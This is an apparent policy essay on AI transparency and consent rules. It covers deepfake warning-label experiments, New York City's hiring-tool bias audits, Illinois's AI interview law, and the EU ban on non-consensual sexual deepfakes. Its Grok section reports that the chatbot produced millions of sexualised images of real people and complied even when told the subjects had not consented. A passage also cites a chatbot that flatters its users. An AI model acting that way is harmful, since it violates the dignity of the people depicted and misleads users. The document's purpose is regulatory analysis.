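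A video of a person is a harder test for a label than a policy argument, because the video itself seems to be evidence. In their first two experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky showed Americans a one-minute clip in which a fictional official, John Carter, appeared to admit taking a bribe. Viewers then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The second experiment, with 275 people, used both a deepfake and a real recording of an actor speaking the same script. A comparison group, which watched a version with the incriminating words drowned out by noise, rated his guilt −0.29 on average.

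| Warning before the video | Guilt after the deepfake | Guilt after the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General: deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect. Some of the remaining effect came from people who believed the warning. Across the three experiments, 54%, 45% and 50% of the viewers who had a warning and accepted that the video was fake still cited its content as a reason for thinking the person guilty. A false warning also made a genuine confession less convincing (right-hand column), which would help anyone who wants to dismiss real footage as a deepfake.

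These groups had only 34 to 40 people each. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, repeated the test with 1,250 British people in each of two experiments. In their deepfake, a woman claims to have seen a local politician drive away from a crash. The warning was blunter than any legal label because it added that the content was "likely to be false". It also appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds. Viewers who saw the warning still thought the politician guiltier than people who never saw the video did. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard a voiceover about the woman's fraud convictions. The warning and voiceover together only halved the video's effect, compared with viewers who got no warning and heard that she was a respected doctor.

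One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. Viewers who learn that the accusation is fake still don't know who drove the car, so they fill the gap with the only name they have. If that's right, these experiments exaggerate the problem somewhat, because their viewers knew nothing else about the fictional people. People who know the woman in the photograph, or hear her deny that she was there, have more information. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that some viewers may have treated the video as part of the story they had to judge.

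*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flatters its users and found a similar split between opinion and influence. A plain AI notice had no significant effect on how people saw the chatbot. More explicit warnings about flattery slightly lowered their trust in it but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

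The broadest synthesis is a 2026 meta-analysis by the IPIE, an international panel that studies the information environment. It combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, labels modestly reduced the credibility of AI-made misinformation on average, but the effects varied so widely that the panel advises against relying on labels alone. Corrections given before people saw the misinformation worked more consistently.

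### What labels cost people who disclose

Labels also change how audiences see the person who used AI. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments and found that disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in people and organisations, because audiences saw their work as less legitimate (*LLM or Human?*, 2026). The experiments had more than 3,000 participants, and the penalty appeared whether or not participants already suspected AI use (*Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 2026). It also appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory (LeeYouk, *Unspectacular Feed*, 2026). Making disclosure routine through a legal duty to label therefore doesn't remove the stigma.

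*LLM or Human?* describes a study by Rae in which readers trusted a text equally with or without an AI label, but saw its creator as less qualified and less hard-working when it was labeled.

The effect of AI labels also shows up outside surveys. *Made with AI* (2025) combined an analysis of TikTok engagement after AI disclosures began there with six experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement, apparently because viewers felt less connected to a creator who seemed to have made less effort. Wittenberg and colleagues found no clear drop in engagement, but they showed viewers a single misleading post rather than the work of a creator they might follow.

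A creator of finance posts told LeeYouk about using AI to extend pictures to fit a layout without disclosing it, and worried that viewers who saw a label would assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past. Where disclosure rules are weakly enforced, creators who follow them lose audience trust that others keep by staying silent.

### The case for labelling anyway

A defender of labels can fairly reply that these experiments mostly test labels on aims they were never suited to. Labels do tell people where content came from. Some of the null results are good news, since honest public information should not become less persuasive because a machine drafted it. In the British experiment, readers of the labelled article supported the policy as much as everyone else. People also want labels. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of participants in the two groups that saw labels wanted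 them on real platforms, and 13.5% were against. Even a small effect, such as three more correct rejections per hundred judgements, can add up to a large number on a platform with millions of users, although the side effects multiply in the same way.

Platforms, journalists and investigators also use this information. A platform that knows an image is AI-made can show it to fewer people, or remove it if it breaks the rules, without having to change viewers' minds. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest pairing labels with measures like these. A journalist can use a mark to check a picture before publishing it, and an investigator can use one to look for the tool that produced it. If the journalist then publishes a correction early enough, it gives people the kind of help that the IPIE found more dependable than labels.

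I think this is the best argument for disclosure, but it supports the provider's hidden mark more than the visible notice, and it depends on platforms acting on the marks. In an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues that LeeYouk cites, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin. Platforms can also label real recordings. YouTube has begun to mark some videos as "captured with a camera" when signed metadata confirms it, which gives viewers a reason to trust those videos rather than to doubt everything else.

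The other reply is that people view posts differently in a survey than in a live feed. In a survey, they look at one or a few posts, know they will be questioned, and answer within minutes. In a feed, they spend seconds on each post and may never see the label. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants missed it even in the survey. This suggests that current estimates of the benefits are too high. But people in a hurry may also rely more on shortcuts, which would make the side effects larger.

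Familiarity with generative AI could also change the results. In the British experiment, the accuracy penalty was 0.16 points smaller among people who had first read the short explanation of generative AI (roughly 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 without it). More than half of the people who got the explanation had heard little or nothing about the technology in mid-2024. Far fewer would say so now, so the distrust of true content may already have faded. Any caution the label produced about false content could have faded too.

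Field trials could settle much of this. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, a trial registered for the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, compares four kinds of label with a control group. Platforms that already label content could run similar comparisons with their own users. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* calls on companies that distribute AI media to share more data on how labels affect audiences.

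## New York City's published bias audits of hiring software

A label describes a single picture or article, but some harms show up only across many decisions. A woman rejected by a company's hiring software can't tell from that one decision whether the software rejects women more often than men. New York City's Local Law 144, adopted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, is meant to make such patterns public.

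The law applies to programs that use machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank or sort job applicants, or employees who are up for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if it does three things:

- It has an independent auditor test the tool for bias at least once a year.
- It publishes a summary of the results on the employment section of its website.
- It tells candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

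These duties fall on the employer, even though most employers lease their tools from vendors who know far more about how the tools work. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### What the auditor calculates

The formula is in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor first works out each group's *selection rate*, the share of its members whom the tool moves forward, and then divides it by the rate of the most-selected group:

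impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women pass, the rates are 40% and 24%, and the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women.

Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. In the example, 32 women would have had to pass for the ratio to reach 0.8. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and an employer can defend a lower ratio by showing that the tool measures something the job requires.

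Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, states that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results. The employer with a ratio of 0.6 can publish it and keep using the tool, as long as it repeats the audit every year. One of the sample audits in the city's rule, for an imaginary tool that scores "culture fit", has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The sample includes only 12 Asian women, so the figure could easily be due to chance, but the rule sets no standard for ruling out chance either. Laws against discrimination still apply, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those claims.

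A good ratio can still mislead when a tool gives scores, because the auditor counts the people in each group who score above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above it, for a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, the interview rate is 4% for women and 16% for men. The ratio of those rates is 0.25, and the employer doesn't have to publish it.

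Missing data cause a second problem, because applicants often don't state their race or sex and the city doesn't let auditors guess. Another sample audit in the rule leaves out 250 such people and reports a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. If 50 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 real audits in *Auditing the Audits* and concluded that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule. Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies using the same tool, which can hide a bad ratio at one of them. All three problems are specification gaps, since an employer can comply fully with the rule and still publish a number that is a poor guide to its own hiring.

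### How many employers published anything

For the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices the way a job seeker would. In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, they spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

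Most companies on the list had hired Cornell graduates, but the researchers also included employers they already knew had posted audits, so the rate of posting among ordinary employers was probably lower. On the other hand, the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email or post.

The documents were also hard to find. Students who failed to find an audit clicked through 19 pages on average. Employers put the documents in page footers, in FAQs or among diversity reports, and a real applicant would have to repeat the search for every job. None of the audits explained its numbers well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

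Later counts are also low. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits up to November 2024 and found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so only someone who had saved the old audit could compare the two.

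### Why silence can't be interpreted

The figures don't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers an employer only if its tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rule, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software on the same applicants, and one may have to publish an audit while the other doesn't, depending on how they use the score. Each company decides whether the law covers it, and outsiders can't see how its managers weigh a score.

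The compliance rate is the number of employers that published an audit divided by the number required to publish one. Eighteen employers published an audit, but nobody outside the companies knows how many were required to. If the law covered only those 18, the compliance rate was 100%. If it covered half of the 391 employers, the rate was about 9%, and if it covered four-fifths of them, about 6%. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which an observer who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, has never heard of the law, or is hiding a bad result.

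The researchers emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law didn't apply to them. Another employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

Wright and colleagues suggest requiring an audit for any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. This seems right to me, because an inspector can check what software does much more easily than what a manager had in mind. The change would remove the reason employers now have to rely less on the software, but they can already get the same benefit by merely saying that they rely less on it.

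### Enforcement and the Comptroller's audit

Rejected applicants cannot sue under the law, so they have to complain to the city. The department asks them to include the name and type of the tool, but someone who never received a notice, which is the most basic breach, has no obvious way of knowing either. By September 2024 the city had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

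In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and re-examined the department's checks on companies. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

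The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results.

Those 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how badly the department checked employers that had made some effort to comply, but not how many employers should have published an audit and didn't, which is probably the larger problem.

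The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though null compliance makes such evidence unlikely to appear. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it.

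Enforcement may get tougher. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He has more money and staff, a new research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and the firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires the city to study how such tools affect employees. Neither change stops employers from deciding for themselves whether the law covers them. In August 2026 the department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, was out of date and still stated that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

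### Can a published ratio do good without a ban?

Defenders of the law can reply that it doesn't need a ban, because other people can act on the numbers. US law can hold an employer liable for *disparate impact*, a practice that disadvantages a protected group even without intent to discriminate. The city's formula follows the federal guidelines, so a rejected woman's lawyer could cite a published ratio of 0.6 in a complaint. Employers could also choose the tool with the better ratios, which would reward vendors for building fairer tools.

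Publishing a ratio that would help a plaintiff is risky for an employer. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 over a year for a single violation, but Wright and colleagues point out that a federal discrimination case can cost much more. Employers who publish in good faith have no legal protection, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client with a bad audit not to publish it and to risk the fine.

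Of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. Buyers who compare published ratios are therefore probably seeing the better results.

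The evidence that published ratios have helped plaintiffs or buyers is weak. Wright et al. and Gerchick et al. studied what employers posted, not what anyone did with it. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes two prominent suits. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant argues that the vendor of a screening tool is liable for discrimination. He sued in February 2023, before the city began enforcement, so published audits can't have prompted the case, though they could still serve as evidence. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is about whether a company that scores applicants owes them the disclosures required of credit bureaus, a question that doesn't depend on impact ratios. Mills also reports a federal memo of June 2026 arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. Federal agencies are now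 less likely to act on a low ratio, which leaves enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states.

There is slightly better evidence that the law changes what employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but has stopped using them for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. Whether applicants gain when an employer drops the software depends on the people who replace it, and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for human recruiters. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studied the auditors, concluded that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer, partly because employers with bad results have to publish them but don't have to stop using the tool.

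### Consent to AI analysis in Illinois

Illinois has tried input permission. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, covers employers who ask applicants to record video interviews and then use AI to analyse them. Before the interview, the employer must tell the applicant about the AI, explain in general terms how it works and which characteristics it evaluates, and get the applicant's consent. The employer may not use AI to evaluate applicants who do not consent.

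On paper, this gives an applicant more than she has in New York. Employers there don't have to offer another selection process, so refusing the tool may mean not applying. Summaries of the law, including DLA Piper's, often mention a right to opt out, but the city's rule only requires the notice to explain how to request another process "if available".

In practice, the Illinois applicant may be no better off, because the Act doesn't require the employer to find another way to assess people who refuse. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 190 consent, and the employer interviews the ten whom the software ranks highest. If nobody has time to watch the videos of the ten who refused, refusing cuts an applicant's chance of an interview from about 5% to zero. The employer loses almost nothing, since it still has 190 candidates. Unlike the woman in the photograph, who could refuse a stranger's request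 without losing anything, a job applicant who refuses loses the chance of the job.

Refusing assessment by hiring software helps applicants more when they have other offers or employers are short of candidates. It would help much more if the law guaranteed a human assessment on equal terms.

Since 2022 the Act has also required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state, but only if they rely solely on AI analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview. An employer can avoid reporting by having a person briefly review the results, much as a New York employer can avoid an audit by giving the software's score a little less weight.

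Illinois has since amended its Human Rights Act to require notice and forbid the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, with effect from January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. This helps an applicant who can't risk refusing more than a consent form does, because she can stay in consideration and still have a claim if the tool discriminates. She would still have to find out that it did, and a published impact ratio would help her.

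## Sexual deepfakes and the move from labels to consent

Consent should work much better for sexual deepfakes than for hiring, because a woman loses nothing by refusing to let a stranger turn her photograph into a sexual picture, while a job applicant who refuses AI analysis may lose her chance of the job. But the law must require consent before anyone makes the picture, and the EU's AI Act didn't do so until December 2026. EU law treated deepfakes as a matter of privacy and transparency, as Euronews (2026) reports, and the Act's only specific rule about them was the labelling duty in Article 50. Lawmakers went further after a chatbot on the social network X made roughly three million sexualised images in 11 days.

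### What happened on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. According to The Independent, users could remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them in sexual positions. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused requests for full nudity but complied with requests to show people in revealing clothes.

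AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits algorithms, collected about 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

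The largest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, which used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised images of men, women or children, which scales up to about three million of the full set. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 a minute and the number showing children at about 23,000.

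Sampling error adds little uncertainty to the total. A 65% share in a sample of 20,000 has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.34 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 points either way, or some 30,000 images. The figure for children rests on only about 100 sampled images, which gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500.

Definitions affect these estimates far more than sampling does. The CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear and swimwear as sexualised, and it included men and children, which helps explain why its share is so much higher than the newspaper's. Nobody can tell from an image alone whether the person in it is real or agreed to it. Three million is therefore a good estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made, but the number made without consent must be smaller.

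X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, which did not protect the people in the photographs. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on editing pictures to undress people, but the standalone Grok app reportedly still allowed this. Reuters later found that Grok was producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women. xAI then removed the ones WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

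### Where the investigations stand

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations within weeks. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, was the first regulator in Europe to act. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal case on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, took proper steps to keep users from seeing it and removed it quickly. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

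The Act gives Ofcom power over the spread of images but much less over their creation. It covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app. A picture that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the web, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, and even then the Act only requires an age check. Three days later a separate law made it a crime in the UK to create sexual deepfakes of adults or to ask for them. The UK's data protection regulator also opened a case about inputs, on whether X and xAI had used people's personal data lawfully.

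Ofcom's researchers planned to audit X and Grok in February and March, using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography without an age check. After X fixed the fault, Ofcom set aside the child protection questions without reaching a finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional notice yet and another update planned by the end of the year.

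The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided on 3 December.

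Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, looked at the risk reports that the law requires X to publish every year. X had produced three, and none of them mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". These disclosures failed in much the same way as New York's hiring audits, where employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. X likewise decided which services its reports should cover.

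### Why a label doesn't address the harm

Labelling had close to ideal conditions in this episode. Grok posted the pictures from its own account, so anyone who knew that Grok was a chatbot knew where they came from on seeing them. The images still kept appearing at about 190 a minute.

Some of the harm from sexual deepfakes depends on a false belief, such as when an employer sees a fake nude picture of a job candidate and thinks it is real. A label could reduce that harm by correcting the belief, but the experiments on fake confessions suggest that it wouldn't remove the harm entirely, because many viewers are still influenced by a video after they accept that it is fake.

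Much of the harm from sexual deepfakes doesn't depend on anyone believing them. The woman depicted knows the picture is fake. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* describes Laura, a British sex worker who publishes sexual photographs of herself. She felt sick when she came across an altered picture online that showed her kissing a celebrity. She was upset that somebody else had decided what her body would appear to do. Nudity can't explain her reaction, since she sells nude pictures. A contribution published by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, adds that such images threaten women whose work requires a public profile, such as candidates for office. Opponents can humiliate a candidate with the pictures even if nobody believes them.

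Platforms and investigators can still use hidden marks on sexual deepfakes, but only to help enforce a separate rule against the pictures. Without such a rule, a platform that detects a properly marked sexual deepfake has no reason to take it down.

### What the EU now prohibits

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments to the AI Act proposed in November 2025, did not include a ban. The member states' governments added one to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament adopted a similar ban at about the same time, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews that lawmakers saw a gap in how the law dealt with deepfakes and used the package to fill it. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on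 24 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the new text of Article 5, which lists the Act's forbidden practices. The text bans putting on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

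The consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular image or manipulation. The wording follows the EU's data protection law, and each word excludes something:

- Consent given under pressure from a partner or an employer isn't freely given.
- Agreement to one picture doesn't extend to the next, because consent must be specific.
- Someone who agrees to a "fun edit" without knowing what it will show isn't informed.
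- Silence, or posting a beach photograph in public, is neither unambiguous nor explicit.

The person in the picture has to consent, so neither the photographer's permission nor a box the uploader ticks on her behalf is enough.

The ban applies to a provider if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited images, as with "nudify" apps that advertise undressing people. It also applies if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably. A general-purpose image generator isn't illegal just because someone could misuse it. The safeguards must take foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making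 such material. Edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown, such as adjusting the lighting in an existing nude photograph, don't count as manipulation.

The rule would probably have covered much, but not all, of what Grok produced in January 2026. Grok was not designed mainly to undress people, so the case would have depended on whether its safeguards were adequate. Users needed only an ordinary text prompt, and it is hard to call safeguards adequate when a system complies after being told that the subject has not consented. But many of the images showed people in bikinis or other revealing clothes, and the ban refers to "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities". A large share of the CCDH's three million images may therefore fall outside it, depending on how the authorities interpret those terms.

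The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, compared with €300 million for breaking the labelling rules. For small and medium-sized companies, as with the labelling fines, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, which its owner may treat as a business expense.

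### A consent rule that depends on the output

The ban combines the two strategies. Consent concerns the use of a person's likeness, which is an input, but the ban requires it only when the system can produce a sexual image of that person, which is an output. Otherwise, it doesn't require the woman's agreement for an app that puts a hat on her in the photograph, or for training a model on her picture.

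Most providers will never ask anyone for consent. A company that runs a general image generator can't tell whether the woman in an uploaded picture has agreed to a sexual image of herself, and verifying it would mean checking her identity and contacting her. Refusing all such requests is much cheaper. A rule that requires consent will therefore work mostly as a ban, and the few providers that want to serve consenting adults, such as performers who want AI-made images of themselves, will have to pay for the checks.

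Because the rule depends on the output, it also avoids a problem that weakens most permission rules, which is that a woman usually cannot find out whether a developer trained a model on her photograph. A regulator, a journalist or a charity can test whether a tool undresses people by uploading a picture of a consenting volunteer and telling the tool that the subject has refused. The tester then has the evidence on screen and doesn't have to wait for a victim to come forward. Victims don't receive the fines, which go to public funds. The European Commission notes that people can also rely on the ban directly in court.

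The AI Act mostly does not cover a stranger who makes a sexual deepfake at home, because it exempts purely personal use. National criminal law applies instead. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publish sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

### Removal on request, and a right over one's own likeness

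The United States targeted the publication of sexual deepfakes rather than the tools that make them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, of identifiable people without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

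Platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal duty began only on 19 May 2026, four months after the wave of Grok images. Even if it had been in force, removal would have been slow. At 190 images a minute, Grok made more than half a million sexualised images in the 48 hours a platform has to act on a request. Each woman would have had to find the pictures of herself, file a request identifying them and repeat this for every new one. The Act's definition of an intimate image also requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct, which excludes most bikini pictures. AI-made images must also be indistinguishable from an authentic picture to a reasonable person, and a defendant could try to argue that a prominent "AI-generated" label makes them distinguishable. Courts may well reject that argument, but if they accepted it, the label would protect the publisher against the woman's complaint.

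Unlike a ban on tools, removal works whatever software made the picture, including a model running on someone's own computer, and the victim doesn't need to know who made it. Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline will delete lawful material rather than check it, and that people will file false requests to get rid of images they merely dislike. These are real risks of any rule triggered by a complaint, though for pictures of this kind, wrongly deleting one usually does less damage than wrongly delaying its removal.

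Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025, through an amendment to its copyright law. Everyone, not only actors and singers, could object when others publish realistic AI-made imitations of their face, body or voice without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death, and parody and satire would remain lawful. The proposal comes closest to treating a likeness as property. It would cover Laura's fake kiss, which contains no nudity and so falls outside the American law and probably the EU ban. But the person imitated would have to notice the imitation and pursue whoever published it.

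| | EU ban on AI tools | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Danish proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule targets | Making the image, through the tool | Publishing the image | Publishing the imitation |
| Who has to act first | The tool's provider, by building safeguards | The person shown, by requesting removal | The publisher, by getting consent |
| What it covers | Intimate parts and sexually explicit activity | Nudity and sexually explicit conduct | Any realistic imitation of a person |
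| Timing | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Crime since May 2025, removal duty since 19 May 2026 | Proposed in 2025, with a planned start on 31 March 2026 |

The difference in the top row reflects a disagreement about pictures that their maker never shares. One view is that a fake image on a stranger's hard drive harms no one until he shares it, and that preventing its creation requires companies to inspect what people do in private. The case for stopping it earlier is that the woman can't control whether he shares it, and nobody can reliably recall a picture once it has spread. The Grok episode strengthens that case because the tool made and published the picture in a single step. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that removing images afterwards, or being transparent about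 them, was "not nearly enough".

### The first days of enforcement

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Only one, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline.

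Few of the sites had shut down or blocked EU visitors before the ban took effect, although the law had been published more than four months earlier. Their operators apparently didn't expect serious consequences, but a check on the first day can't show that the ban has failed.

Their confidence has some basis. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X, but national authorities deal with most of the small sites. Member states were supposed to name those authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months before the ban took effect.

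Britain's experience suggests that existing authorities will also struggle. Ofcom has already fined a nudification site for having no proper age checks. But Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, concedes in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that collecting money from overseas sites without British assets can be particularly difficult. Ofcom needs a court order to have a site blocked, and it can't get one merely because the owner hasn't paid. A site can also block British visitors until Ofcom loses interest, then reopen. Griffiths asks for orders that would automatically cover mirror sites, which are copies of a blocked site at a new address.

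The European Commission has therefore turned to the companies that lead users to these tools. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop people from finding and downloading nudification apps. This seems the most promising part of the effort so far, since a site's operator in a distant country can ignore a fine but still needs visitors.

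Enforcement won't reach every app. Hugging Face prohibits non-consensual sexual imagery, but AI Forensics audited small apps that developers share there alongside their models and found that only 3% moderated their own output, The Next Web reports. If authorities close one app, the model behind it stays available, and another developer can build a new app on it.

### Is the standard too vague?

Critics of the ban can fairly object that its test for general image generators is vague. A provider has to decide which outcomes are "reasonably foreseeable" and which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", and it risks a fine of up to 7% of turnover if it gets this wrong. A cautious company might refuse to generate medical illustrations, art or sex education material. The ban also took effect before the European Commission had finalised its guidelines, which are open for comment in draft until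 8 January 2027.

The objection doesn't apply to the sites that are still online. A service that advertises undressing people is intended for that purpose, so nobody needs to assess its safeguards to know that it is illegal. Enforcement against those sites is weak because of problems with jurisdiction, staffing and money, which clearer wording wouldn't fix.

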